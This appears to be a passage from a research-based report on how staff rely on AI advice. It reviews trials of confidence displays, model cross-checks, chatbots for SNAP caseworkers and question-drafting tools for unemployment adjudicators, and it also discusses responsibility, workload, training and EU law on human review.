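An organisation can correct the label by comparing past answers with the truth and showing 75% instead of 90%. That stops staff from deferring too much, but they still can't tell which 25 answers are wrong. To help with that, the figure must vary from case to case with the tool's accuracy. Suppose a better score divides the same 100 answers into 60 marked 95%, of which 57 are right, and 40 marked 45%, of which 18 are right. Staff who follow the AI on the 60 and use their own judgement on the 40 will get 89 right if they keep their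 usual 80% accuracy on those 40, or somewhat fewer if these cases are also harder for people.

Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that showed clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, showing certainty improved diagnostic performance overall, but performance fell when the AI appeared highly certain, possibly because clinicians stopped checking its answers. In the other, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. Errors in high certainty figures are therefore the riskiest, so an organisation with limited time should first check the calibration of the AI's most confident answers.

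### A check by other models

Other models can rate the AI's answer, and the screen can show staff a warning when the ratings are low. This is useful if the models tend to make different mistakes.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up to the first Qazi trial, tested such a warning. Its 72 physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set general expectations, and an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be very small or quite large.

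Three LLMs each rate how likely the recommendation is to be right, and the software averages their ratings to set the light. For example, if green meant 80% or more and red meant below 50%, ratings of 90%, 80% and 40% would average 70%, and the physician would see amber. According to the trial's registry entry, the three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. One of the raters was therefore the model that had given the advice, and the check was not fully independent.

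Averaging three models' ratings doesn't protect against mistakes the models share. Suppose each model wrongly approves one wrong answer in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will approve only one wrong answer in 125, but if they make exactly the same mistakes, all three will approve one in five. Each of those answers will get a green light, which gives physicians a reason to accept an answer they might have doubted on its own. LLMs learn from much of the same text, so some shared mistakes are likely.

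The trial may have understated this problem. The researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was not rating its own mistakes and had a fair chance of recognising them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the same model is more likely to rate the answer highly. Before a hospital relies on such a light, it should test the light on errors that its tool has made.

The trial also cannot isolate the effect of the traffic light, because everyone in the treatment group saw both cues. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it cannot show which recommendation is wrong, but it might have made physicians more careful in general. A trial with four groups, shown neither cue, only the traffic light, only the benchmark figure, or both, could separate the effects. Adding a group shown lights in random colours would test whether the ratings have to be accurate or whether any warning makes physicians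 look harder.

### Quotations from the source

Quoting the source lets staff check an AI's claim against text the AI did not write. An LLM that reports a penicillin allergy can show the relevant line in the patient's record, and a benefits chatbot can cite the policy that supports its answer. Comparing a claim with a quoted sentence is usually quicker than searching the whole record or manual.

An LLM can invent a quotation or alter one. Software can catch this by searching the source for the exact words, and can withhold any passage it doesn't find. A real quotation that doesn't support the answer is harder to catch. The passage may come from an old version of the rules, or from notes that a later test result contradicts. Suppose a manual counts gifts as income but exempts small ones two paragraphs later. A caseworker who sees only the first rule will feel more certain of a wrong answer.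 The display should show the surrounding text and the document's date, and let the reader open the document at that page. Even then, the reader can't tell from a quotation whether the AI left out other relevant evidence.

Quotations are supported more by argument than by trials. They fit the theory in *In Search of Verifiability* well because they give people something specific to check. People also ask for them. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with health professionals, patients, students and other staff. The source of the AI's information was among the features participants mentioned most when asked open questions about transparency. But people who want a source may not read it, so an organisation should record how often staff open it, particularly when the AI's answer is wrong.

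### A test for any display

A useful display must affect staff behaviour differently when the AI's advice is right than when it is wrong. A simple measure is the share of right advice that staff follow minus the share of wrong advice that they follow. This gap should be wider with the display than with the answer alone.

Suppose staff who see only the AI's answer follow 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, a gap of 30 points. If adding an explanation raises these rates to 90% and 60%, the gap is unchanged, and the explanation has only made the AI more persuasive. If adding a quotation from the source instead changes the rates to 85% and 35%, the gap grows to 50 points, and staff have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

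By this standard, none of the additions that Xu and colleagues tested clearly helped lay users. Each mole had only two possible answers, so a user who was wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. Compared with the plainest display, LLM explanations increased agreement with right advice by 4.8 points and with wrong advice by 6.5 points. The increases were 2.3 and 2.4 points for similar images, and 0.9 and 0.7 points for heat maps.

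Spitzer and colleagues reported how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's. The ranges below cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

| GPT-4's advice | Matched when right | Matched when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The list fails badly because radiologists accepted far more wrong advice with it and no more right advice. Step-by-step reasoning passes narrowly. Spitzer and colleagues argue that it helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes, which is true compared with the list. But compared with the short answer, radiologists accepted wrong advice about as often and gained mainly by accepting more right advice. These rates are rough because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always on the same ones.

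A display can fail the test and still raise average accuracy, as the LLM explanations did for lay users. An organisation could probably get much of that gain by telling staff to follow the AI more often, and it would lose the gain if the tool became less accurate. A fair test should randomly assign staff to see the same right and wrong answers with or without the display. The wrong answers should include mistakes the tool has made.

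## Building assistants for benefits staff

Benefits staff might want an AI assistant for two different tasks. A caseworker may need to know what a rule says about a client's situation, and can find the answer in a policy manual. An adjudicator with a disputed claim usually knows the rule but not what happened, and has to get the facts from people who disagree. Researchers have run a randomised experiment on each task.

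### How chatbot accuracy affected caseworkers

Gosciak and colleagues wanted to know how accurate a chatbot has to be to help caseworkers, so they set its accuracy themselves. They recruited 125 nonprofit caseworkers, who cannot grant or refuse benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions on California's version of SNAP. The questions came from a set of 770 based on mistakes that government eligibility workers often make, and at least two SNAP auditors verified each answer.

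One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Only clients who are disabled or at least 60 can deduct it, so the caseworker had to check a card listing the client's age, disability status and other details.

A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the card and the question. The other 94 also saw a suggestion, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. LLMs had written the suggestions in advance, and reviewers had picked the most helpful right answer and, if there was one, the most plausible wrong answer. The researchers chose which to show so that the suggestions were right on 53% to 100% of the questions, depending on the caseworker.

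| Suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots helped on average, and the suggestions took no extra time. The median time per question was 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without. However, the caseworkers didn't have to write prompts or rephrase ones that failed, which they would have to do with a real chatbot.

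The gains flattened once the chatbot was right more than about 80% of the time, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". Each extra point of chatbot accuracy raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 0.7 points between the first two chatbot bands in the table, but by only about 0.3 between the last two. This flattening is uncertain, because only 17 people were in the middle band and a straight line fits the scores about as well. But caseworkers with the best chatbots clearly still fell short of them, getting about a quarter of the questions wrong. Since those chatbots made at most two mistakes in 45 questions, nearly all of the caseworkers' errors came from rejecting a correct suggestion.

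Inattention doesn't explain the gap. Halfway through, the researchers told participants to choose an obviously wrong option as an attention check, and 37% failed. Those who passed did hardly any better with the best chatbots, at 77%.

The caseworkers did not seem especially distrustful, although Gosciak and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of trust. On average they thought that 76% of the suggestions were right, and they said they had followed 70%. They had trouble knowing which ones to reject. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.04 with its true accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also agreed with bad chatbots about as often as with good ones. The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept a suggestion was how often they had accepted earlier ones. An office therefore can't learn how accurate its chatbot is by asking the staff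 who use it.

### The break-even accuracy

The same experiment can be used to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be before caseworkers do better with it than without it. If *a* is the share of suggestions that are right, then:

- expected staff accuracy = *a* × accuracy with right advice + (1 − *a*) × accuracy with wrong advice

The chatbot breaks even when this equals the accuracy of staff without advice. For a fair comparison, Gosciak and colleagues looked only at the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. They classed each question as easy, medium or hard by how well the control group did on it. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

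| Questions | Wrong advice | No advice | Right advice | Break-even *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 18.5% | 38.0% | 72.9% | 36% |
| 4 easy | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% | 17% |

Across all 35 questions, wrong advice lowers caseworkers' accuracy by 19.5 points and right advice raises it by 34.9, so the chatbot must be right at least 19.5 / (19.5 + 34.9) = 36% of the time to avoid lowering accuracy overall. On easy questions, wrong advice lowers accuracy by 45 points and right advice raises it by only 10, because most caseworkers already knew the answer. This raises the break-even rate to 81%, or 86% among caseworkers who passed the attention check. Because there were only four easy questions, the data can't support an estimate more precise than 80% to 85%.

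The experiment was inspired by a chatbot that Nava, a company that builds technology for public services, had made for caseworkers in Los Angeles. The chatbot answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when the researchers removed the answer options, which is closer to how caseworkers would use it. If the chatbot were equally accurate at every level of difficulty, caseworkers using it at 85% accuracy would gain 37 points on hard questions and 2 on easy ones. At 76%, they would still gain 32 points on hard questions but would lose 3 on easy ones.

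In practice, chatbots are probably more accurate than their average on questions that people find easy. About a third of the study's 89 questions were easy, but the researchers used plausible wrong LLM answers for only four of those, compared with 20 of the hard ones. An organisation should therefore measure its chatbot's accuracy separately on routine and difficult questions, because a loss on the routine questions that staff face most often might not show in the average.

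The calculation assumes that the chatbot's overall accuracy doesn't change how staff react to right or wrong advice. This seems true within the experiment. Once the researchers accounted for whether a suggestion was right, the chatbot's overall accuracy made almost no difference to whether the caseworker answered correctly. But this was over only 45 questions, and staff who used a bad chatbot for months would probably hear about its mistakes and start to ignore it. The break-evens of 17% and 36% are also well below the lowest accuracy tested, so they don't justify deploying a chatbot that is wrong most of the time.

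The break-even in an office is probably higher than these figures, because the researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools, and 45% of them normally use Google more than once a day. If searching and asking colleagues raised accuracy without the chatbot from 38% to 55%, and staff with the chatbot skipped those steps, the break-even on the 35 questions would rise from 36% to 67%.

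The formula also counts all mistakes equally, although telling an eligible client not to bother applying does more harm than asking for an unnecessary document. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps should not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. That goes further than their results support, since correct advice could help most with the eligibility questions that caseworkers find hard. Requiring caseworkers to find the rule in the source before telling a client not to apply would keep most of that help.

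### Nava's chatbot in use

In the experiment, caseworkers saw a suggestion with every question, whether or not they wanted one. A real chatbot usually responds only when asked. This should reduce the harm on easy questions, because caseworkers who are sure of a rule won't normally ask about it. It also means the chatbot can help only if staff remember to use it.

Nava's chatbot searches documents its developers approved in advance, finds the passages closest to the caseworker's question, and has an LLM write a plain-language answer from them. Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot* explains that the answer comes with quotations from the sources. If a question is outside its scope, the chatbot is supposed to reply that it doesn't know or link to the topic.

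Chen, Esposito and colleagues say in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that these guardrails prevent hallucinations (statements an LLM makes up). The guardrails may well reduce hallucinations, but a chatbot can work from approved documents and still give a wrong answer. When the chatbot they tested failed the open-form questions, it had often focused on a minor point in the rules that did not answer the question.

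The suggestions in the experiment had no quotations, so the results may understate what a chatbot with quotations could do. Gosciak and colleagues are studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate.

The 14-week pilot gave 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County access to the chatbot, inside a website they already used to look up benefits. About 65% of them tried it, and those who did sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined during the pilot and varied between sites. Organisations that dealt quickly with new clients used it more than those that managed the same cases over a long period, and the heaviest users worked where managers and colleagues encouraged it.

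Caseworkers sent one prompt a week, but they may not have needed more. In the experiment, whose participants included 41 caseworkers from the pilot, 52% said that a question they couldn't answer came up a couple of times a month or less. Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that some staff checked a client's benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that the chatbot existed.

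Other caseworkers had reasons that a designer could address. Some worried about passing on outdated rules and wanted every answer to show when it was last updated. Some needed local information, such as nearby shelters and hotlines, but the pilot version covered only state and federal programmes. Others found it faster to give the client a phone number, or preferred to check each programme's official website. The last group may have been right to do so, and an organisation that only tried to increase chatbot use could make their answers worse.

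The pilot provides little evidence on whether the chatbot improved caseworkers' advice. Chen and colleagues report a 40% improvement in accuracy, but this seems to be the relative gain in the experiment, where average accuracy rose from 49% to about 70% with simulated suggestions. It does not measure how accurately caseworkers advised real clients. The pilot was also inconclusive on whether the chatbot made the work less burdensome, because the sample was small and few participants completed the final survey. Two of the six evaluators work for Nava, though they openly reported the decline in use and the mixed satisfaction scores.

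The answers were also too hard to read, averaging a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level when the recommended level is 8th grade. They were still easier to read than the policy manuals, which require college-level reading, but a caseworker who reads an answer aloud to a client will often have to simplify it and could introduce a mistake.

### A policy tool for government caseworkers

Code for America and Anthropic have begun their partnership with a similar assistant for government caseworkers, who can grant or refuse SNAP benefits. Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* calls it the SNAP Policy Navigator. A caseworker might ask how a change in income affects a client's benefits. According to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026), the tool uses Anthropic's Claude models to consult federal regulations, state manuals and policy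 directives, then answers in plain language, with sources and suggested next steps.

It connects to these documents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI applications retrieve information from outside sources. This should help with the outdated rules that worried Nava's users, as long as someone updates the documents whenever the law changes. SNAP rules have changed a lot since Congress passed a major budget law in July 2025.

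Jana Rhyu, a vice president at Code for America, told Route Fifty that the caseworker "gets clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility". But if a caseworker asks whether a particular student is exempt from a rule, and the whole case depends on that exemption, the answer is effectively a decision. A suggested next step may also direct the caseworker's actions rather than just explain the rule.

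The break-even accuracy is likely to be higher for these caseworkers than for the nonprofit staff. They have more training in SNAP and deal with fewer programmes, so more of the questions will be easy for them. If they already answer 75% correctly and react to advice as the nonprofit caseworkers did on easy questions, the tool will have to be right more than about 81% of the time before it helps. The best score on the Public Benefits Bench is lower, at about 77%, but that test uses different questions, and a tool with the right documents might do better.

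Code for America announced the partnership in May 2026 and has not published accuracy figures or results for caseworkers. It also plans tools that review eligibility documents and draft messages to clients. Each tool needs its own test, because a caseworker who can spot a badly written message may still miss an error in a document review.

### Suggesting questions in disputed claims

The second task arises when an employer and a former employee disagree about why a job ended. In US unemployment insurance, a worker generally qualifies only if they lost or left the job through no fault of their own. An adjudicator receives an account from each side. If the accounts conflict or leave something out, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions to the worker, the employer or both. This can take weeks.

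Magesh and colleagues, a team centred on Stanford's RegLab, worked with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department to find where AI might help. They watched adjudicators at work and found that many kept their own spreadsheets of questions, which they searched, copied from and edited for each claim. Newer adjudicators took a long time to learn which questions would get them the facts they needed.

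The resulting tool uses two LLMs. The first reads both accounts and suggests topics to follow up, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator picks from these topics and can add others or give further instructions. The second LLM then drafts the questions, and the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to them before finalising the list. Neither model suggests whether to grant the claim.

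Colorado required that claimants' data stay on systems it controlled, so the team used small open models that could run there. They trained the question-drafting model on 46,000 examples based on past claims, using only work by adjudicators whom managers had identified as among the most experienced. Before training, a larger model corrected the grammar of the adjudicators' original questions and made them more specific.

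There was no answer key for what made a good set of questions, so the researchers asked six quality reviewers and senior managers at the agency to compare two sets for the same claim and say which would be better to send to a real person. The reviewers did not know whether a person, the tool or both had written each set.

This method avoids forcing a complicated judgement into a checklist that researchers made up. But it measures what the agency's own experts prefer, not whether the questions led to a correct decision. If those experts share a blind spot, such as not asking about a common but little-known ground for leaving a job, the comparison won't reveal it.

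### The Colorado trial

Eight adjudicators worked on 200 historical claims in which the worker had quit. They used the tool in alternate weeks, and whether each started with or without it was random. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and the adjudicators produced 788 drafts. Because adjudicators vary so much, it was important that this design allowed comparisons both of the same person's work with and without the tool and of different people's work on the same claim.

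The tool did not make adjudicators noticeably faster. They averaged 4 seconds less per draft with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.8). A few more of the simplest claims went through very quickly, but on complicated ones, editing the draft used up the time adjudicators had saved. They asked slightly more questions with the tool (4.3 instead of 3.8) and followed up on 87% of claims with or without it.

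Reviewers also saw no clear difference in quality between questions that adjudicators wrote with and without the tool (p = 0.37). Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, though only half thought it saved time.

The agency would have reached a different conclusion if it had compared the tool only with its past work. The reviewers also compared new drafts with the questions the agency had originally sent to the parties.

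| New draft | Comparisons | New draft preferred | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the tool alone | 90 | 54% | 31% |
| Written by a trial adjudicator without the tool | 105 | 56% | 26% |

The tool alone seemed to do better than past practice, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.1). But adjudicators without the tool beat past practice by at least as much. They may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator, since the agency had not chosen them at random. They also had no backlog to clear and knew researchers were studying their work. An agency that introduced the tool and then compared the new questions with the old ones could easily have credited the software with an improvement that came from giving adjudicators more time.

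Magesh and colleagues think the tool might still help less experienced adjudicators and make decisions more consistent. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the tool, and their unaided drafts were worse than their colleagues'. This is encouraging, but it comes from only two people, and the researchers grouped them by their comments about the tool, not by experience. A trial with newly hired adjudicators would test the idea properly.

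The researchers also found no sign that adjudicators relied on the tool too much or too little. Adjudicators used the drafted questions unchanged 22% of the time and discarded them entirely only 1% of the time. Reviewers preferred the edited versions to the tool's drafts, so editing improved the drafts. However, the amount of editing is weak evidence about reliance, because adjudicators should leave a good draft alone. The trial did not test whether adjudicators noticed when the tool left out an important topic, which is probably its most harmful possible mistake.

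The tool used a small model from the Llama 3 family, so a newer model's output might need less editing and save more time. A newer model wouldn't necessarily improve the questions much for adjudicators who already write good ones when they have time.

### Questions instead of verdicts

Suppose a care worker quits and says the night shift was dangerously understaffed, while the employer says she just stopped coming. One assistant might suggest refusing the claim because she left without good cause. Another might suggest asking her whether she reported the problem to a manager, and when.

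The first assistant gives the adjudicator a conclusion to anchor on. To reject it, the adjudicator has to work out the case independently, which may require facts that aren't in the file yet. The second assistant's suggestion is much easier to judge, because the adjudicator can see from the two accounts whether the question is relevant without knowing who is telling the truth. After the replies arrive, the adjudicator still has to decide whom to believe, apply the law and give reasons.

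A wrongful refusal also does much more harm than a pointless question. If the adjudicator accepts a wrong verdict, the care worker loses her benefits unless she appeals, whereas a pointless question takes her a few minutes to answer. Extra questions are still a burden, especially for people who struggle with forms, and half a question more per claim adds up over thousands of claims.

Suggested questions still influence the outcome, because adjudicators can decide only on the facts they have collected. If the tool suggests three questions about the care worker's attendance and none about staffing, the file will contain plenty of evidence for the employer's version and little for hers. If the list looks complete, the adjudicator may assume nothing is missing, which is an error of omission.

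Having the adjudicator note the main topics before seeing the tool's list could reduce this risk. The tool would then add any topics the adjudicator missed. This would take a little longer, but topics are quicker to write than full questions, and the agency would also learn which topics the tool tends to leave out. Magesh and colleagues did not test this order or a tool that suggests verdicts, so the case for suggesting questions rather than verdicts is based on reasoning and on other experiments on anchoring.

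An assistant that answers questions about benefits rules could also ask caseworkers about the client. In the SNAP experiment, four questions had answers that depended on details such as the client's age or disability. Caseworkers got these right 33% of the time without advice and 7% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. A chatbot that first asked whether the client was over 60 or disabled would draw the caseworker's attention to the fact that decides the answer and be less likely to give a rule that doesn't apply to the client.

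## Setting responsibility, workload and training

In the Colorado trial, even adjudicators without the tool wrote better questions than the agency had previously sent out, possibly because they had no backlog to clear. Working conditions can therefore matter as much as the software. An organisation decides who answers for a mistake, how long staff have for each case and what they learn about the tool. Each of these choices can change how staff rely on the tool's advice, even if the interface stays the same.

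### Who answers for a mistake

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether physicians use AI advice differently depending on who they are told is responsible. In an online experiment, 96 licensed physicians in China each diagnosed ten vignettes. For each vignette, they recorded their diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. They could change their diagnosis if it differed from GPT-5.2's.

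The researchers randomly assigned 24 physicians to each of four groups. Physicians in the last group in the table saw a reminder to verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision, but only when they disagreed with the AI.

| What physicians were told | Final diagnosis correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
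| The physician is solely responsible | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| The physician and the AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| A reminder of responsibility at each disagreement | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

Telling physicians they were solely responsible made no clear difference, perhaps because most already assumed it. Those told they shared responsibility were far too confident. They were also less accurate than physicians told nothing, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

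It is less clear that responsibility caused the improvement. According to the trial's protocol, physicians in the reminder group also saw the AI's confidence level. The reminder told them to check, which might have helped even without any mention of responsibility. A fairer test would show every group the same confidence level and remind one group to check without mentioning who is responsible.

The physicians also worked fast. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), puts the whole session, including ten cases and a questionnaire, at about ten minutes. A reminder to slow down may help more at that pace than in a clinic, and Liu and Wu note that its effect could fade as physicians get used to it. The physicians also faced no real liability. The trial is a good reason to try a prompt at the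 point of disagreement, but it is weak evidence about how an organisation should assign legal responsibility.

In a real workplace, the blame for a mistake often depends on whether staff followed the tool. Suppose a physician and an AI disagree, one of them is right, and the physician wants to avoid blame. The expected blame for each choice is:

- following the AI = chance that the AI is wrong × blame for following wrong advice
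- overriding the AI = chance that the AI is right × blame for overriding right advice

If overriding correct advice brings three times as much blame as following wrong advice, a physician will override only when they think the AI is more than 75% likely to be wrong. A physician who thinks it is 60% likely to be wrong will still follow it. Blame could be this uneven in a hospital that investigates every override that turns out badly but treats following the AI as standard practice.

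Suppose the hospital warns physicians that they alone will answer for any harm from AI advice, so that following wrong advice brings three times as much blame as overriding right advice. Physicians will then reject advice that is more than 25% likely to be wrong, including much that is probably right. If both mistakes harm patients equally, the threshold should be 50%. The hospital can get closer to that by asking, after either kind of mistake, whether the physician made a reasonable check given the time and information available.

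Albright's research on judges fits the first pattern. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes it as showing that judges follow an algorithm's bail recommendation partly because it shields them from blame if the defendant reoffends. The paper's own field experiment suggests that a prediction can also expose staff to blame.

An experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg involved 86 caseworkers at public employment offices and the 3,183 job seekers they helped. The caseworkers could sanction people who did not meet their obligations, but the experiment was mainly about how much help they gave. An algorithm predicted how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of the job seekers. The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment.

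Instead, caseworkers gave more attention to people whom the algorithm expected to find work soon. When caseworkers saw a prediction of 90 days or less, the chance of a second meeting within a month rose by about 6 percentage points, but it did not rise for people with long predictions. Job seekers with short predictions also found work sooner if their caseworker had seen the prediction, and the share who left unemployment within three months was about 7 percentage points higher.

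Arni and Körtner explain this as an attempt to avoid blame. If a job seeker is still unemployed after six months, a supervisor usually can't tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was hard. The caseworker looks more at fault if the job seeker was predicted to find work in two months than if the prediction was a year. Caseworkers therefore gain most by helping people who were predicted to find work quickly but might not without help.

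The explanation fits the data well. When caseworkers saw no predictions, they did not give more meetings to people they expected to find work quickly, so a general preference for easy cases is unlikely to be the cause. But Arni and Körtner inferred the fear of blame from a mathematical model and did not measure it. They could test it by randomly varying whether supervisors can see the predictions.

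The predictions were also very poor. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. Caseworkers still changed whom they helped because of the predictions. An organisation should therefore decide before launch whether managers may use a tool's predictions to judge staff, because staff may start working to meet the predictions.

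### How long staff have per case

Suppose a government caseworker who can grant or refuse benefits reviews an AI's recommendations and is expected to make 60 decisions in a seven-hour day, or one every seven minutes. If checking a file takes 12 minutes, the caseworker can check at most 35 files and has to decide the other 25 cases without checking them to meet the target.

Checking 35 files would leave no time for the other 25 decisions. If it takes two minutes to open a case and accept the recommendation, the caseworker can check only 30 files and has to accept the recommendation in the other 30 (30 × 12 + 30 × 2 = 420 minutes).

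A caseworker who checks only 30 of 60 recommendations has a formal right to override all of them, but has no basis for overriding the 30 that nobody checked. If six of the 60 are wrong and the caseworker chooses which files to check at random, about three of the mistakes will go through unchecked. If a full check finds four mistakes in five, the caseworker will catch two or three of the six.

Overriding also takes time. If a caseworker spends ten minutes writing the reasons for an override, they have ten minutes less to check other files. A caseworker who finds a mistake therefore falls further behind than one who doesn't look, and a manager who sees only the number of completed decisions will think the second caseworker is doing better.

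The organisation could assign more caseworkers, since checking all 60 files would take 720 minutes, or the full working day of 1.7 caseworkers. A display that links each figure to the right page of the pay stub might cut a check to seven minutes. All 60 checks would then just fit into one caseworker's day, with no time left for overrides. If neither is possible, the organisation can at least choose which 30 files get a check. For example, if the AI recommends refusing 20 of the 60 applications, the caseworker could check all 20 and a random ten of the recommended approvals, so that no wrongful refusal goes through unchecked.

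Adding a safeguard without giving staff time for it can make decisions worse. The Swiss caseworkers were asked to fill in an extra questionnaire that the algorithm needed for its predictions. They found it slow and repetitive, and Arni and Körtner report that most refused to complete it until supervisors made it almost compulsory. Staff could also resist having to explain each override, and the easiest way to avoid writing an explanation is to accept the recommendation.

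Before setting a target, an organisation should time experienced staff as they check real files thoroughly. It can then multiply the time per file by the number of cases to see whether staff have enough hours for the review it promises.

### What training changes

There is little evidence that AI literacy courses enable staff to spot a tool's mistakes. The physicians in Qazi's trial had all taken one, yet they scored much lower when the advice contained errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped, but it did not prevent the drop in scores.

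In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and did not change for 94. Students with the weakest first answers gained the most.

The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Both those who got worse and those who improved rated its influence higher than those whose accuracy did not change. They could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Every student attended the lecture, so this study can't show what the lecture added either.

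Training can more easily persuade staff to use a tool than to use it as intended. In the Swiss experiment, participation was low until caseworkers were reminded at a training session why the project mattered, and then it settled at around 90%. But those caseworkers used the predictions in the opposite way to what the canton intended. Attendance and usage figures are therefore poor evidence that training has worked.

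Some staff also use tools that their employer never introduced. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in UK public services. Several described council staff secretly putting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT. Poor workforce preparation was one of the main problems the interviews revealed. Training that covers only the official tool would miss this use.

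Practising on seeded errors (mistakes put into the advice on purpose) lets staff see the tool be wrong and may lead them to check it more carefully. In a laboratory experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who trained with a reliable aid. Their checking was still incomplete, and the participants were not clinicians or benefits staff.

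Practice may be particularly useful in benefits work, where staff seldom learn whether a decision was right. A trainer can immediately tell a caseworker that the chatbot cited an old income limit and show where to find the current one. The errors planted in practice cases should resemble mistakes the tool makes, because learning to spot obvious errors won't help staff catch plausible ones.

The exercise also needs plenty of correct advice. If 5 of 20 practice answers are wrong, a caseworker who rejects everything will catch all five errors but also reject 15 correct answers, so the trainer has to score both. Staff should know that the tool is wrong less often in real use than in the exercise. Otherwise, they may go from relying on it too much to relying on it too little.

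### What the law asks of human review

European law has the most detailed general rules on human review of AI, but many do not apply yet. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of benefits does.

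Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the safeguards must include at least the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision.

An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone sign every automated decision. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A benefits agency whose officials nearly always follow a risk score may therefore fall under Article 22, even though a person formally makes each decision.

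The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and the systems public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system.

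Organisations that use a high-risk system have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed both duties and weakened an existing one on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

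| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | In application since May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 4, on AI literacy | In application since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as benefits eligibility | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in products such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency could therefore run an old system for more than three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply to it.

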